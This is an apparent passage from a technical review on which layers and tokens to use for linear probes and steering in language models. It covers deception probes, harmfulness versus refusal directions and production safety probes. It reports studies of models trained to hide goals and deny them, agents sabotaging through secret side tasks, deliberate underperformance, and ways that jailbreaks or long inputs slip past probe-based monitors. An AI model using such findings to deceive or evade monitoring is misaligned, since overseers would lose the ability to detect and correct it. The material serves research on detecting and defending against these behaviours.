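This works well if the profile has one broad peak. In Gemma-3-27B, for instance, a preference probe from any layer between 26 and 35 would have done about equally well. If there are two separate peaks, the choice of peak matters more, because the probes at each may use different directions and may detect different properties of the text.

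The validation set often can't decide between them. Suppose the true accuracies of two layers are 90% and 89%, the validation set has 500 examples, and exactly one of the two probes is right on 8% of them. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{500}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the worse layer wins about one time in five. Fresh data can also move the peaks themselves, as happened in Henry's experiments.

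A larger validation set of the same kind solves only the sampling problem, because a layer that detects only violent vocabulary can still score far higher than the others. For this reason, *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* warns that scores on familiar data are often misleading.

### Deception and truthfulness

Many deception probes follow a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The model receives a system prompt to be either honest or deceptive, then a factual statement that is the same in both cases. A linear probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new scenarios, such as concealed insider trading. AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

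*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same design to ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, and the results were less encouraging. The average AUROC was 0.689. On questions where the model knows the facts but is under pressure to lie, it was 0.374, so the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones more often than not. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. When scores on familiar data are this close to perfect, a layer sweep can show almost no difference between layers.

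To see which design choices matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, tokens and layers. In Gemma, the choice of layer explained 2.7% of the variance in performance, compared with 70.6% for the system prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 5.8% and 71.0%. However, the Gemma sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, all between about half and three quarters of the way through the network. The choice among these three layers hardly matters, but an early layer could still be much worse.

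Training data can even make a concept appear to fade with depth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes for the true answer had an AUROC near zero on deceptive answers at the final layer when they were trained only on contexts in which the model complied and answered truthfully. In those contexts, the true answer is always the answer the model gives, so a probe can learn either one. A probe that learned the given answer would be expected to score near zero on deceptive answers. When the training set also included deceptive contexts, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer. Someone with only the truthful contexts would probably have wrongly rejected the final layer.

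Role-play causes similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes on characters who state falsehoods, and describes the probes' training data as the biggest difference between them.

There is no standard depth for truthfulness either. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the average probe score for truthfulness rose most steeply at layer 14 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B but at layer 1 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. For toxicity, the steepest rise was late in both models, at layer 22 in Gemma and layer 14 in Llama. The truthfulness result in Llama is doubtful, because removing the features that supposedly contributed to the probe's score left the score almost unchanged.

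The best results on unfamiliar deception come from much larger training sets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to consider false. They used the transcripts to train probes on nine open models, including some of the largest available. In one test, agents had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In the largest model of each of the three families, most probes had an AUROC above 0.90. Performance was still improving with more data when the researchers reached the full training set.

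The same approach did well on some lies that a reader can't detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, but only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, that figure rose to 0.93. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal until it sees such an example, in which case no choice of layer would have helped before then.

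### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A harmful request usually leads to a refusal, so a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests may learn to predict the refusal instead of the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at cases where they disagree, namely harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations at two tokens:

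- At the last token of the user's instruction, the requests grouped by harmfulness, whether or not the model went on to refuse.
- At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that closes the user's message, they grouped by whether the model refused.

Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens and found the grouping by harmfulness only at the end of the instruction. A researcher who tests every layer at the final token of the prompt could therefore choose one that works very well for reading a concept other than harmfulness.

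Steering supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. The researchers followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

The position matters because some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, suppress refusal but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations at the end of the instruction. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But attackers may be able to weaken both signals. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress harmfulness and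 refusal before the answer begins, and proposes fine-tuning that couples the two directions.

Reading at the end of the instruction also has a weakness, because the activations there partly reflect which token comes last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at this position, at layers 11 and 13, in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained the readings, probably because the harmful and harmless instructions ended differently. Subtracting the average reading for each final token is a simple correction. With this correction, the harm readings of models trained in the same way had an average correlation of 0.74, about the same as their refusal readings.

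Probes for whether a model is aware of being tested are especially prone to this kind of error, because test prompts tend to be tidier and more artificial than real requests. A probe can detect that difference even if the model doesn't use it to judge whether it is being tested. Comparing layers for this concept would require tests and real requests with the same format, length and subject. It would also require cases in which the model's written reasoning treats a real request as a test, or the reverse.

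### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In some cases the choice of layer seems to matter less. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each set of stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions that explained half of the variance in emotionally neutral texts, because these directions had sometimes disturbed the readings.

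To compare layers, they computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors,

$$G_\ell(i,j) = \cos\big(v_i^{(\ell)}, v_j^{(\ell)}\big),$$

at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model, and then measured how similar the resulting tables were. The tables were very similar from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Fear stayed close to anxiety and far from joy, for example. Someone who wants to know which emotions the model treats as related would get much the same answer from any of these layers.

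Since all the emotion vectors may rotate together between layers, a probe from one layer may fail at another. The vectors also respond to different things at different depths. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The "terrified" score showed no clear difference between the doses in the early layers, but was much higher for the dangerous dose in the later layers. Similarly, the early layers gave "happy" and "not happy" similar scores at the emotion word, and the later layers told them apart. An early layer could therefore be used to monitor emotional vocabulary, but monitoring the meaning of a situation requires a later one. Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model for most of their work.

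The choice of token also mattered. Emotion scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's answer, had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores in the answer, compared with 0.59 for scores at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message.

### Predicting the layer from loudness

A full sweep over $L$ layers and $P$ token positions requires $L \times P$ probes, with labels for every position. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that requires neither labels nor probes. The score builds on the Jacobian lens (J-Lens), which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier that year.

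Like the logit lens, the J-Lens turns a middle-layer activation into probabilities for the next token. But it first estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer. The matrix of these effects, averaged over many texts and positions, is $\bar J_\ell$. Multiplying an activation by this matrix translates it into the final layer's format, and the model's output step does the rest:

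$$\text{JLens}_\ell(h) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \bar J_\ell h).$$

(In practice there is also a normalisation before $W_U$.) The loudness of a concept is the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to a list $V$ of words related to it:

$$\text{loudness}_\ell(h) = \log \sum_{v \in V} \text{JLens}_\ell(h)_v.$$

The loudest layer is the one with the highest average over tokens and texts.

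Dimofte and colleagues tested this on two open models that navigate grid mazes and reason in writing before each step. They stopped the reasoning at various tokens, forced the model to choose one of four directions, and trained probes to predict the choice from the activations. The word list for "direction" had several hundred tokens, including translations and arrows.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was 15, where a linear probe was 80.0% accurate. In a full sweep of the layers, accuracy was highest at layer 17, at 81.8%. Removing a random fifth of the word list never changed that model's loudest layer. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, layer 27 was the loudest and tied with layer 19 for the highest probe accuracy.

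These predictions are good, but they were easy to get right because accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B barely changed between layers 11 and 20. The researchers acknowledge that loudness didn't clearly beat taking the middle layer, and they haven't tested loudness on a profile with two separate peaks. Results for a second concept, the layout of the grid, were inconclusive because the probes could hardly decode it at any layer. Deception would be even harder, since there is no obvious list of words that a model is likely to produce when it deceives.

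*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the structure of feature graphs to predict a probe's accuracy at each layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the method requires a trained probe, so it helps explain the results of a layer sweep and doesn't remove the need to run one.

Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens than for choosing layers. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes did 12 to 16 percentage points better on the loudest tokens than on random ones, while the loudest layer was less than 2 points behind the best layer. Loud tokens were still easier to decode when the researchers left out direction words and their neighbours.

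Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how much the treatment of tokens can matter at a fixed layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes learned from short prompts, but some of the test prompts hid an attack in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code:

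| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% |

A plain average dilutes a few suspicious tokens among thousands of harmless ones. The last two probes both contain a small neural network, so that can't explain the gap between them on long attacks. A layer sweep with the plain average might have made it seem that no layer could detect long attacks.

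### Reading several layers at once

A probe can avoid the choice between two peaks by reading both. The simplest way is to train a probe at each layer and average their scores. Another is to join the activations into one long vector and train a single linear probe on it:

$$s = b + \sum_\ell w_\ell \cdot h_\ell.$$

Joint training allows one layer to correct another. Suppose a coordinate holds the concept plus an irrelevant signal, $c+n$, at layer 10, and only the irrelevant signal, $n$, at layer 20. Subtracting the layer 20 value from the layer 10 value gives $c$, while averaging them gives $c/2+n$, which has more irrelevant signal relative to the concept than layer 10 alone. Averaging helps when the layers make errors on different examples.

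Anthropic uses a joint probe in a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the joined activations of several layers and averages its scores over a sliding window of tokens. Tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks suggest that the paper's probes are about as robust as small classifiers fine-tuned for the task, with negligible extra computation. Because these tests compare probes with separate models, they don't show whether reading several layers works better than reading one.

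The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, and no tester in over 1,700 hours found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to every target question. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required. This figure is low mainly because the probe reuses activations that the model has already computed and few exchanges reach the separate classifier, which needs more computation. A probe that reads only one layer would save computation in the same ways.

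Google DeepMind's one-layer probes also informed safeguards now used in Gemini. The best probe had an overall error close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. We can't tell from the two companies' results which design is better, because the models, attacks and measures all differ.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probes on the same data. On Kimi K3, the model where the differences were largest, the results for detecting sabotage were:

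| Probe | Tokens it reads | Trained parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear probes | One | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Average of small neural networks | One | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Joint probe on means and covariances | Final question and answer | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Joint transformer probe | Final question and answer | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The joint probes did best here, but they also read more tokens and are more flexible than the averaged linear probes. On the other larger models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of one another. Since every probe read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of relative depth, the comparison doesn't show how well a single layer would have done.

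A multi-layer probe takes little computation to run. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per activation vector, a linear probe on all 60 layers has 480,001 parameters and needs about 0.0005% as much computation per token as the model. Training is more demanding. At two bytes per number, the activations for a million tokens take up 16 gigabytes for one layer and 960 for all 60. Kramár and colleagues found that, even with one layer, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. A probe with more parameters can also pick up accidental patterns in a small dataset more easily.

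Reading from a few well-spaced layers is a sensible compromise. Another option, between a probe and a separate classifier, is to retrain only the model's final layers for the task. Anthropic reports that its best method of this general kind added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%.

### A worked choice between two peaks

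Suppose a probe for harmful requests in a 40-layer model has peaks at layers 8 and 26. The developer has labelled requests from five sources and wants no more than 1% false alarms. I would not start by collecting more validation data of the same kind.

 

To prove a gap of half a point between the layers would take thousands of extra examples, and those examples would share whatever flaws the first ones had. It is better to begin with tests that can move or eliminate a peak:

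1. Choose the token. Compare the end of the instruction with the end of the prompt, using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Keep the position where the scores follow harmfulness, and recompute the profile there. Suppose that both peaks remain.
2. Compare the two probes on the same validation examples. Out of 1,000 requests, layer 8 gets 950 right and layer 26 gets 956. Only layer 8 is right on 27 of them, and only layer 26 on 33. The difference is 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.8, so this is a tie.
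3. Control the wording. Write 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests that share the same alarming words, final tokens and typical length. If the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.80 at layer 8 but only to 0.94 at layer 26, the shallow peak mostly reflects vocabulary. The standard error is about 0.014, so a gap this large decides the matter in favour of layer 26.
4. If both layers pass, leave out one source at a time. Train on four sources, test on the fifth, and count the harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms. Layer 8 might catch 90%, 88%, 86%, 85% and 41%, and layer 26 might catch 84%, 83%, 82%, 80% and 72%. Layer 8 wins on four sources out of five, but attackers can choose the kind of request that it misses, so layer 26 is the safer choice.
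5. Try both layers together. In step 2, at least one probe was right on 983 requests, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their verdicts would reach only 98.3%. A joint probe could do better, because it sees the activations themselves. Train one and repeat steps 3 and 4.

Moving the probe slightly past a peak is unlikely to change classification much, since Henry found almost no difference there. Late reversals don't matter in this example either, because harmfulness is a property of the request, though they would matter for a probe meant to predict the model's answer.

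With 300 harmful requests per source, each catch rate in step 4 has a standard error of up to 3 points. If the joint probe raises the worst rate from 72% to 80% or more without more false alarms, it is worth the extra storage and training. If the worst rate stays near 72%, the developer should use only the layer 26 probe and test it once on data not used in any of these steps.

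## Choosing the layer at which to intervene

Changing a concept by adding its direction to the activations (steering) or removing it (ablation) works only if the change affects what the rest of the network computes. A layer where a probe reads the concept well may not meet this condition, because the probe only requires the concept to be present in the vector it reads.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to $h_\ell$, the input of layer $\ell$. Every layer adds its output $F$ to the residual stream, so the final vector changes by

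$$h'_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{final}} = v + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \big[F_{\ell'}(h'_{\ell'}) - F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\big],$$

where the primes mark the steered run. The vector $v$ travels to the output step directly. The sum is the response of the remaining layers, which may amplify the change, ignore it or cancel it.

A 28-layer model might represent a text's sadness as a direction at layer 10, then use that direction in layers 11 to 18 to make sadder words more likely. If nothing cancels the direction, a probe can still read it at the last layer. Adding the direction at layer 10 changes the model's words, but adding it at the last layer does so only if the direction itself raises the logits of sad words, because layers 11 to 18 have already run.

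### Steering emotion in three models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer in three open models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for neutral samples from the average for an emotion, then removed the two directions of greatest variation from the difference. They scaled the resulting direction to 12% of the length of the current activation vector, so that the push had the same relative size at every layer. The model then wrote up to 80 tokens in response to a neutral prompt. They measured the steering effect as the rise in the average probability that a separate classifier assigned to the target emotion in the text.

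| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (relative depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best layers for reading and steering are 7 to 10 layers apart, more than the five layers Wang and colleagues had set in advance as their criterion. No model met the alternative criterion they had also set, a correlation below 0.30. All three correlations are positive, so layers that are better for reading still tend to be somewhat better for steering.

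For Qwen, the "reading" curve shows only how well a probe trained on audio or images recognises emotion in text, using whitened activations. The best accuracy from audio to text was about 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. An ordinary text probe may work best at a different layer from the one where transfer between media is best.

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best in the same narrow band of depth in every architecture, while the best layer for reading varies. They tested three models, which is too few to establish this. The band covers about 26% of the network's depth. If each model's best steering layer were equally likely to be at any depth, all three would fall within a band of width $r$ with probability $3r^2 - 2r^3$, which is about one in six for $r = 0.26$.

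MiniCPM adds little support, because it hardly responded to steering. When Wang and colleagues steered it towards joy at four layers at once, the probability of joy rose by only 0.022, with a confidence interval that included zero. Its peak at layer 19 could easily be noise. The best steering layers for the other two models are at opposite ends of the band.

### What the 26-fold gap compares

Wang and colleagues also report that steering in the middle of the network is about 26 times as strong as steering at the best layer for reading. The figure comes from steering Qwen towards joy on 30 prompts:

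| Steered layers | Rise in joy | 95% confidence interval | Same test with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

Steering at layer 18 alone was about 7 times as strong as at layer 27. Steering at all four layers was 3.6 times as strong as at layer 18 alone, and so about 26 times as strong as at layer 27 (0.549 compared with 0.021). The factor of 26 therefore reflects both the choice of layer and the number of layers steered.

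Even that factor of 7 is very uncertain. The two intervals overlap, and the one for layer 18 just includes zero. If the two runs were independent, the difference of 0.131 would have a standard error of about 0.10 and a p-value of about 0.17. Both runs used the same prompts, so a paired comparison might be more precise. Ratios are also unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.05, which is well inside its interval, the factor would be 3.

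A sweep over all 28 layers provides better evidence, with 20 prompts and five random seeds for each layer, emotion and steering strength. At the stronger setting, joy rose most at layer 18, by 0.194, and effects were close to zero in the first six layers and the last three. Layer 27 is therefore a poor place to steer this model towards joy, although the data don't reliably show how much worse it is.

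The evidence for other emotions is thinner. In the sweep, the largest effect was 0.079 for anger and 0.040 for sadness, and sadness had a second peak at layer 5 when the push was weaker. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate texts generated with the four-layer method from 150 prompts. Its ratings for joy rose by 0.246, but those for sadness and anger rose by only about 0.02.

Steering at more layers doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of layers. For joy, eight pairs had a larger effect than their two single-layer effects added together. For sadness, six pairs did worse than the best single layer.

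To explain why layer 27 fails, the researchers used the logit lens to track the rank of the word for the target emotion. It typically ranked around 10,000th in the vocabulary up to layer 22, then jumped to the top at layer 23. They suggest that steering works at layers where the emotion is already represented but the word is not yet fixed. A simpler explanation is that layer 27 is the last layer, so a vector added to its output reaches only the output step. A direction that separates joyful samples from neutral ones doesn't have to point towards joyful words.

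Wang and colleagues turned their idea into a formula for the steering effect at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{steer}(\ell) \propto \max\big(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell) - \theta\big) \times \max\big(0,\ \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau\big)$$

The first factor requires probe accuracy above a threshold $\theta$, and the second requires more than $\tau$ remaining layers. With both thresholds chosen separately for each model, the formula correctly predicts layer 20 as the best steering layer for Qwen, but gives layer 16 instead of 15 for Phi-4 and layer 10 instead of 19 for MiniCPM. Two adjustable thresholds can be fitted to a single peak fairly easily, so the close matches for Qwen and Phi-4 are weak evidence for the formula.

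### Predicting steering with the logit lens

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In this study, a measure of readability predicts where steering works, and the best layers to steer are near the end of the network.

The tasks have single-token answers, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token first. To steer toward a chosen answer, Billa took the average activation of the prompts with that answer, subtracted the average activation of the other prompts, and added the difference to the activations of those other prompts. The steering effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the chosen answer.

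In Gemma-2-2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in all five groups of tasks. It rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, and steering worked best at layers 22 to 24. In one demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 didn't change the continuation.

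Billa compared several rules for choosing the layer. The table gives the steering effect at the layer that each rule selects:

| Task | Best layer in a full search | Best layer by logit lens | Second-to-last layer | Best layer by trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word forms and opposites | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
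| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing a layer with the logit lens works well if the last layer is excluded. When Billa included that layer, the lens selected it for geography, and steering there had almost no effect. But simply using the second-to-last layer works nearly as well, so these results don't show much need for a lens.

The logit lens is more useful for predicting which concepts can be steered at all. Billa tested 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, it was about 0.5 in two of the models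 and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

Billa explains the correlation through the model's output step, $C$. This step is roughly linear, so adding a direction $d$ gives

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d).$$

If $C(d)$ is high for the chosen answer, that answer's probability rises. The logit lens uses the same $C$, so near the end of the network it comes close to calculating the effect of steering in advance. This also explains the exception of "even" and "odd", where steering had almost no effect although the lens was right on 27% of prompts at its best layer. The steering direction ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens.

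Interventions at early layers fail even though the model is sensitive to changes there. Billa also added small random vectors at each layer and measured how much the logits moved. On the arithmetic task, a random vector of a given length moved them about 2.5 times as much when added at layer 18 as at layer 24. Later layers responded strongly to the change at layer 18, but not in a way that favoured a particular answer.

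### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies agree that a trained probe's accuracy poorly predicts where steering works, although Billa tested this on only three groups of tasks. They define readability differently. A trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples, while the logit lens can use only directions that the model's output step already turns into the right word.

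The two tests also differ in what steering has to achieve. Billa measured the probability of one specific next token, which a late push can raise directly. Wang and colleagues measured the tone of a longer text, which depends on many words. A third difference is the size of the push. Billa added the unscaled difference between the averages, so layers where the averages were close received a small push. Wang and colleagues fixed the relative size of the push. Running both tests on the same model and concepts would show which difference matters most.

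The best layer also depends on the concept. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered six open vision-language models with directions from pairs of images with and without a concept. They recorded the layer at which each steered answer came closest to the concept in meaning. In the two Gemma 3 models, which have 4 and 27 billion parameters, the results were:

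- Objects, such as a cat or an apple, had two peaks, one in the middle and one at the end.
- Visual styles had no clear preference.
- Emotions were concentrated in the middle layers.
- Abstract concepts, such as justice, were concentrated in the late layers.

The middle layers were therefore best for emotions, as in Wang and colleagues' study, while the late peak for objects resembles Billa's results for single words. The pattern was similar in both sizes of Gemma but differed considerably between model families, which is evidence against using the same range of layers to steer every architecture. Work on refusal has also found that an intervention can succeed at some layers and fail at others.

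A large internal effect doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Deng and colleagues measured how much steering boosted a concept's logits. In the smaller Gemma model, the largest boost was many orders of magnitude greater for objects than for emotions, yet at the best layer the model named the object in 60% of cases and the emotion in 90%.

### Non-linear before linear

Steering can also fail because a layer holds a concept in a form that adding one fixed direction can't change. To look for such cases, Billa trained a small neural network $f$ to correct the activation before the output step, so that the step reads $h + f(h)$ instead of $h$. If this non-linear probe finds the right answer and the logit lens doesn't, the information is available but the output step can't yet use it. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods first found the answer at these layers:

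| Task | Non-linear probe right on over 50% of prompts | Logit lens right on over 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Layer 1 | Layer 19 |
| Geography | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
| Arithmetic | Layer 11 | Layer 21 |
| Word forms and opposites | Layer 19 | Layer 18 |
| Analogies | Layer 20 | Layer 17 |

For sequences, the non-linear probe was 18 layers ahead of the linear one. Billa infers that the model first encodes such concepts non-linearly and later converts them into a linear form.

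But "linear" here means readable by the model's own output step. A trained linear probe scored above 93% at every layer in all five groups, which suggests that some linear information was present from the start in directions the output step doesn't use. That score may be weak evidence, because the probe seems to have separated prompts with the chosen answer from all the others, and only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer. Always guessing "other" on those prompts would then be right 98% of the time.

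The non-linear probe may also have computed part of the answer itself. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the model only has to carry "Wednesday" to the last position, because the probe can learn that "Thursday" follows. A control task with random answers, like the one Hewitt and Liang designed, would show how much the probe can learn this way.

A tuned lens provides some evidence for Billa's interpretation. Even with its linear translation, it found the answers only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens did, so some of the information may be non-linear. However, this lens learned its translation from general text, and a linear map trained on the tasks might find the answers even earlier.

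### Self-repair

Later layers can cancel a push, even one in a useful direction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a related effect when they switched off one attention layer of a language model and another layer compensated for part of the loss. They also found late feed-forward layers that lower the probability of the leading answer.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, found an apparent case of self-repair in steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. Linear probes predicted these ratings from the activations with a typical error of 0.09, after the ratings were rescaled to 0–1. The researchers tried to steer the model with the probes' weights at a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the network, where the probes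 were close to their most accurate.

The ratings didn't change. To find out why, the researchers probed the steered activations at later layers. The effect on happiness was visible where they had added the vector but vanished within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted until the output. They conclude that later layers correct a change at one layer but can't fully correct repeated changes.

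The probes at different layers may use different directions, so the result doesn't prove that the layers cancelled the vector. If a concept's direction turned by the average amount within a region in Henry's models, a vector that survived intact would register on a later probe at less than a third of its original strength. If the activations also grew longer, the vector would matter even less. One could separate these explanations by measuring the difference between the steered and unsteered runs along the added vector. If that difference shrinks from layer to layer, later layers are cancelling the vector.

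The choice of direction matters too. When Bigelow and colleagues used the difference between class averages instead of the probe's weights, steering at a single layer was effective. A probe's weights show how best to separate the examples, which isn't always how the examples differ. In the earlier example, one coordinate holds $c + n$, the concept plus an irrelevant signal, and another holds only $n$. The best probe has the weights $(1, -1)$, but happier stories raise only the first coordinate. When we steer with the probe's weights, half of the squared length of the push comes from lowering the second coordinate, which happier stories never do and which may have no useful effect on later layers.

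Probe weights had a larger maximum effect on the target emotion, but the difference of averages affected other emotions less.

When Deng and colleagues subtracted visual concepts from their models, the models mentioned those concepts less, but internal activation for them surged. The researchers interpret the surge as compensation for the conflict between the subtraction and what the image shows.

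### Removing a concept direction

Henry used ablation to test whether the regions around separation peaks matter to a model. The basic operation removes the unit concept direction $u$ from every activation at a layer:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

This test is partly circular, because $u$ is the difference between the class averages divided by its length, and the separation score measures that same difference. If $D$ is the difference before ablation, the difference afterwards is

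$$D - (u \cdot D)\,u = 0.$$

Separation at the ablated layer therefore falls to zero for any concept in any model, even if the model never uses the direction. Only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative, as Henry acknowledges. If separation is still low there, later layers haven't rebuilt the difference from other directions or positions.

In Henry's companion paper, removing the concept direction reduced separation by an average of 66.3% across 472 combinations of concept and model, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The damage therefore depends on which direction is removed. But a random direction is a weak baseline, because in a space with a thousand dimensions it accounts on average for only a thousandth of the squared distance between the class averages.

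The effect also varies between regions. For temporal order in Pythia-1.4B, removing the direction reduced separation by 46.5% in the region around layer 4 and by 77.5% in the region around layer 12. This may be because the model relies more on the deeper region, or because fewer layers remain after it to rebuild the concept.

The results did not support Henry's prediction that ablation in the middle of a region would suppress the concept most for the least damage to unrelated abilities. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, ablation suppressed the concept about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed. Damage to other abilities was lowest in the late layers, so the best place to intervene was after the region. The choice of layer mattered more in the Qwen and Gemma families.

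Henry attributes the contrast to how redundantly the models encode a concept. But the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models are also older than the Qwen and Gemma ones, so other differences between the model families could also explain the contrast. Henry rates the prediction as partially supported in a third paper, which covers 17 concepts instead of seven. The choice of region mattered there, but choosing the peak within it brought no benefit.

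In Gemma 2, ablating a single direction had a weak effect even where separation was strong. Copying whole activations from one run to another recovered the concept almost completely, which shows that it was present and used. The model probably spreads the concept over several directions, so removing one leaves enough for later layers to use.

Comparisons between peaks and other layers are also partly circular in a second way, because Henry chose the peaks for their high separation. Ablation had an effect in 98% of the low-scoring "gentle" regions and at 28% of layers far from any peak when the threshold for an effect was a reduction of 20 percentage points. The ratio between these two rates depends heavily on the threshold, rising from about 1.7 at 5 points to about 20 at 50 points.

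Measuring behaviour instead of separation avoids both problems. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property.

Henry's third paper includes a small behavioural test of this kind, which ablates the concept direction at one layer at a time. In 27 of 28 models, the ablation had a specific effect on next-token predictions, so the directions influence what these models write. But ablating the direction at a separation peak suppressed the concept no more than ablating it at a matched control layer.

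## Whether networks work through fixed stages

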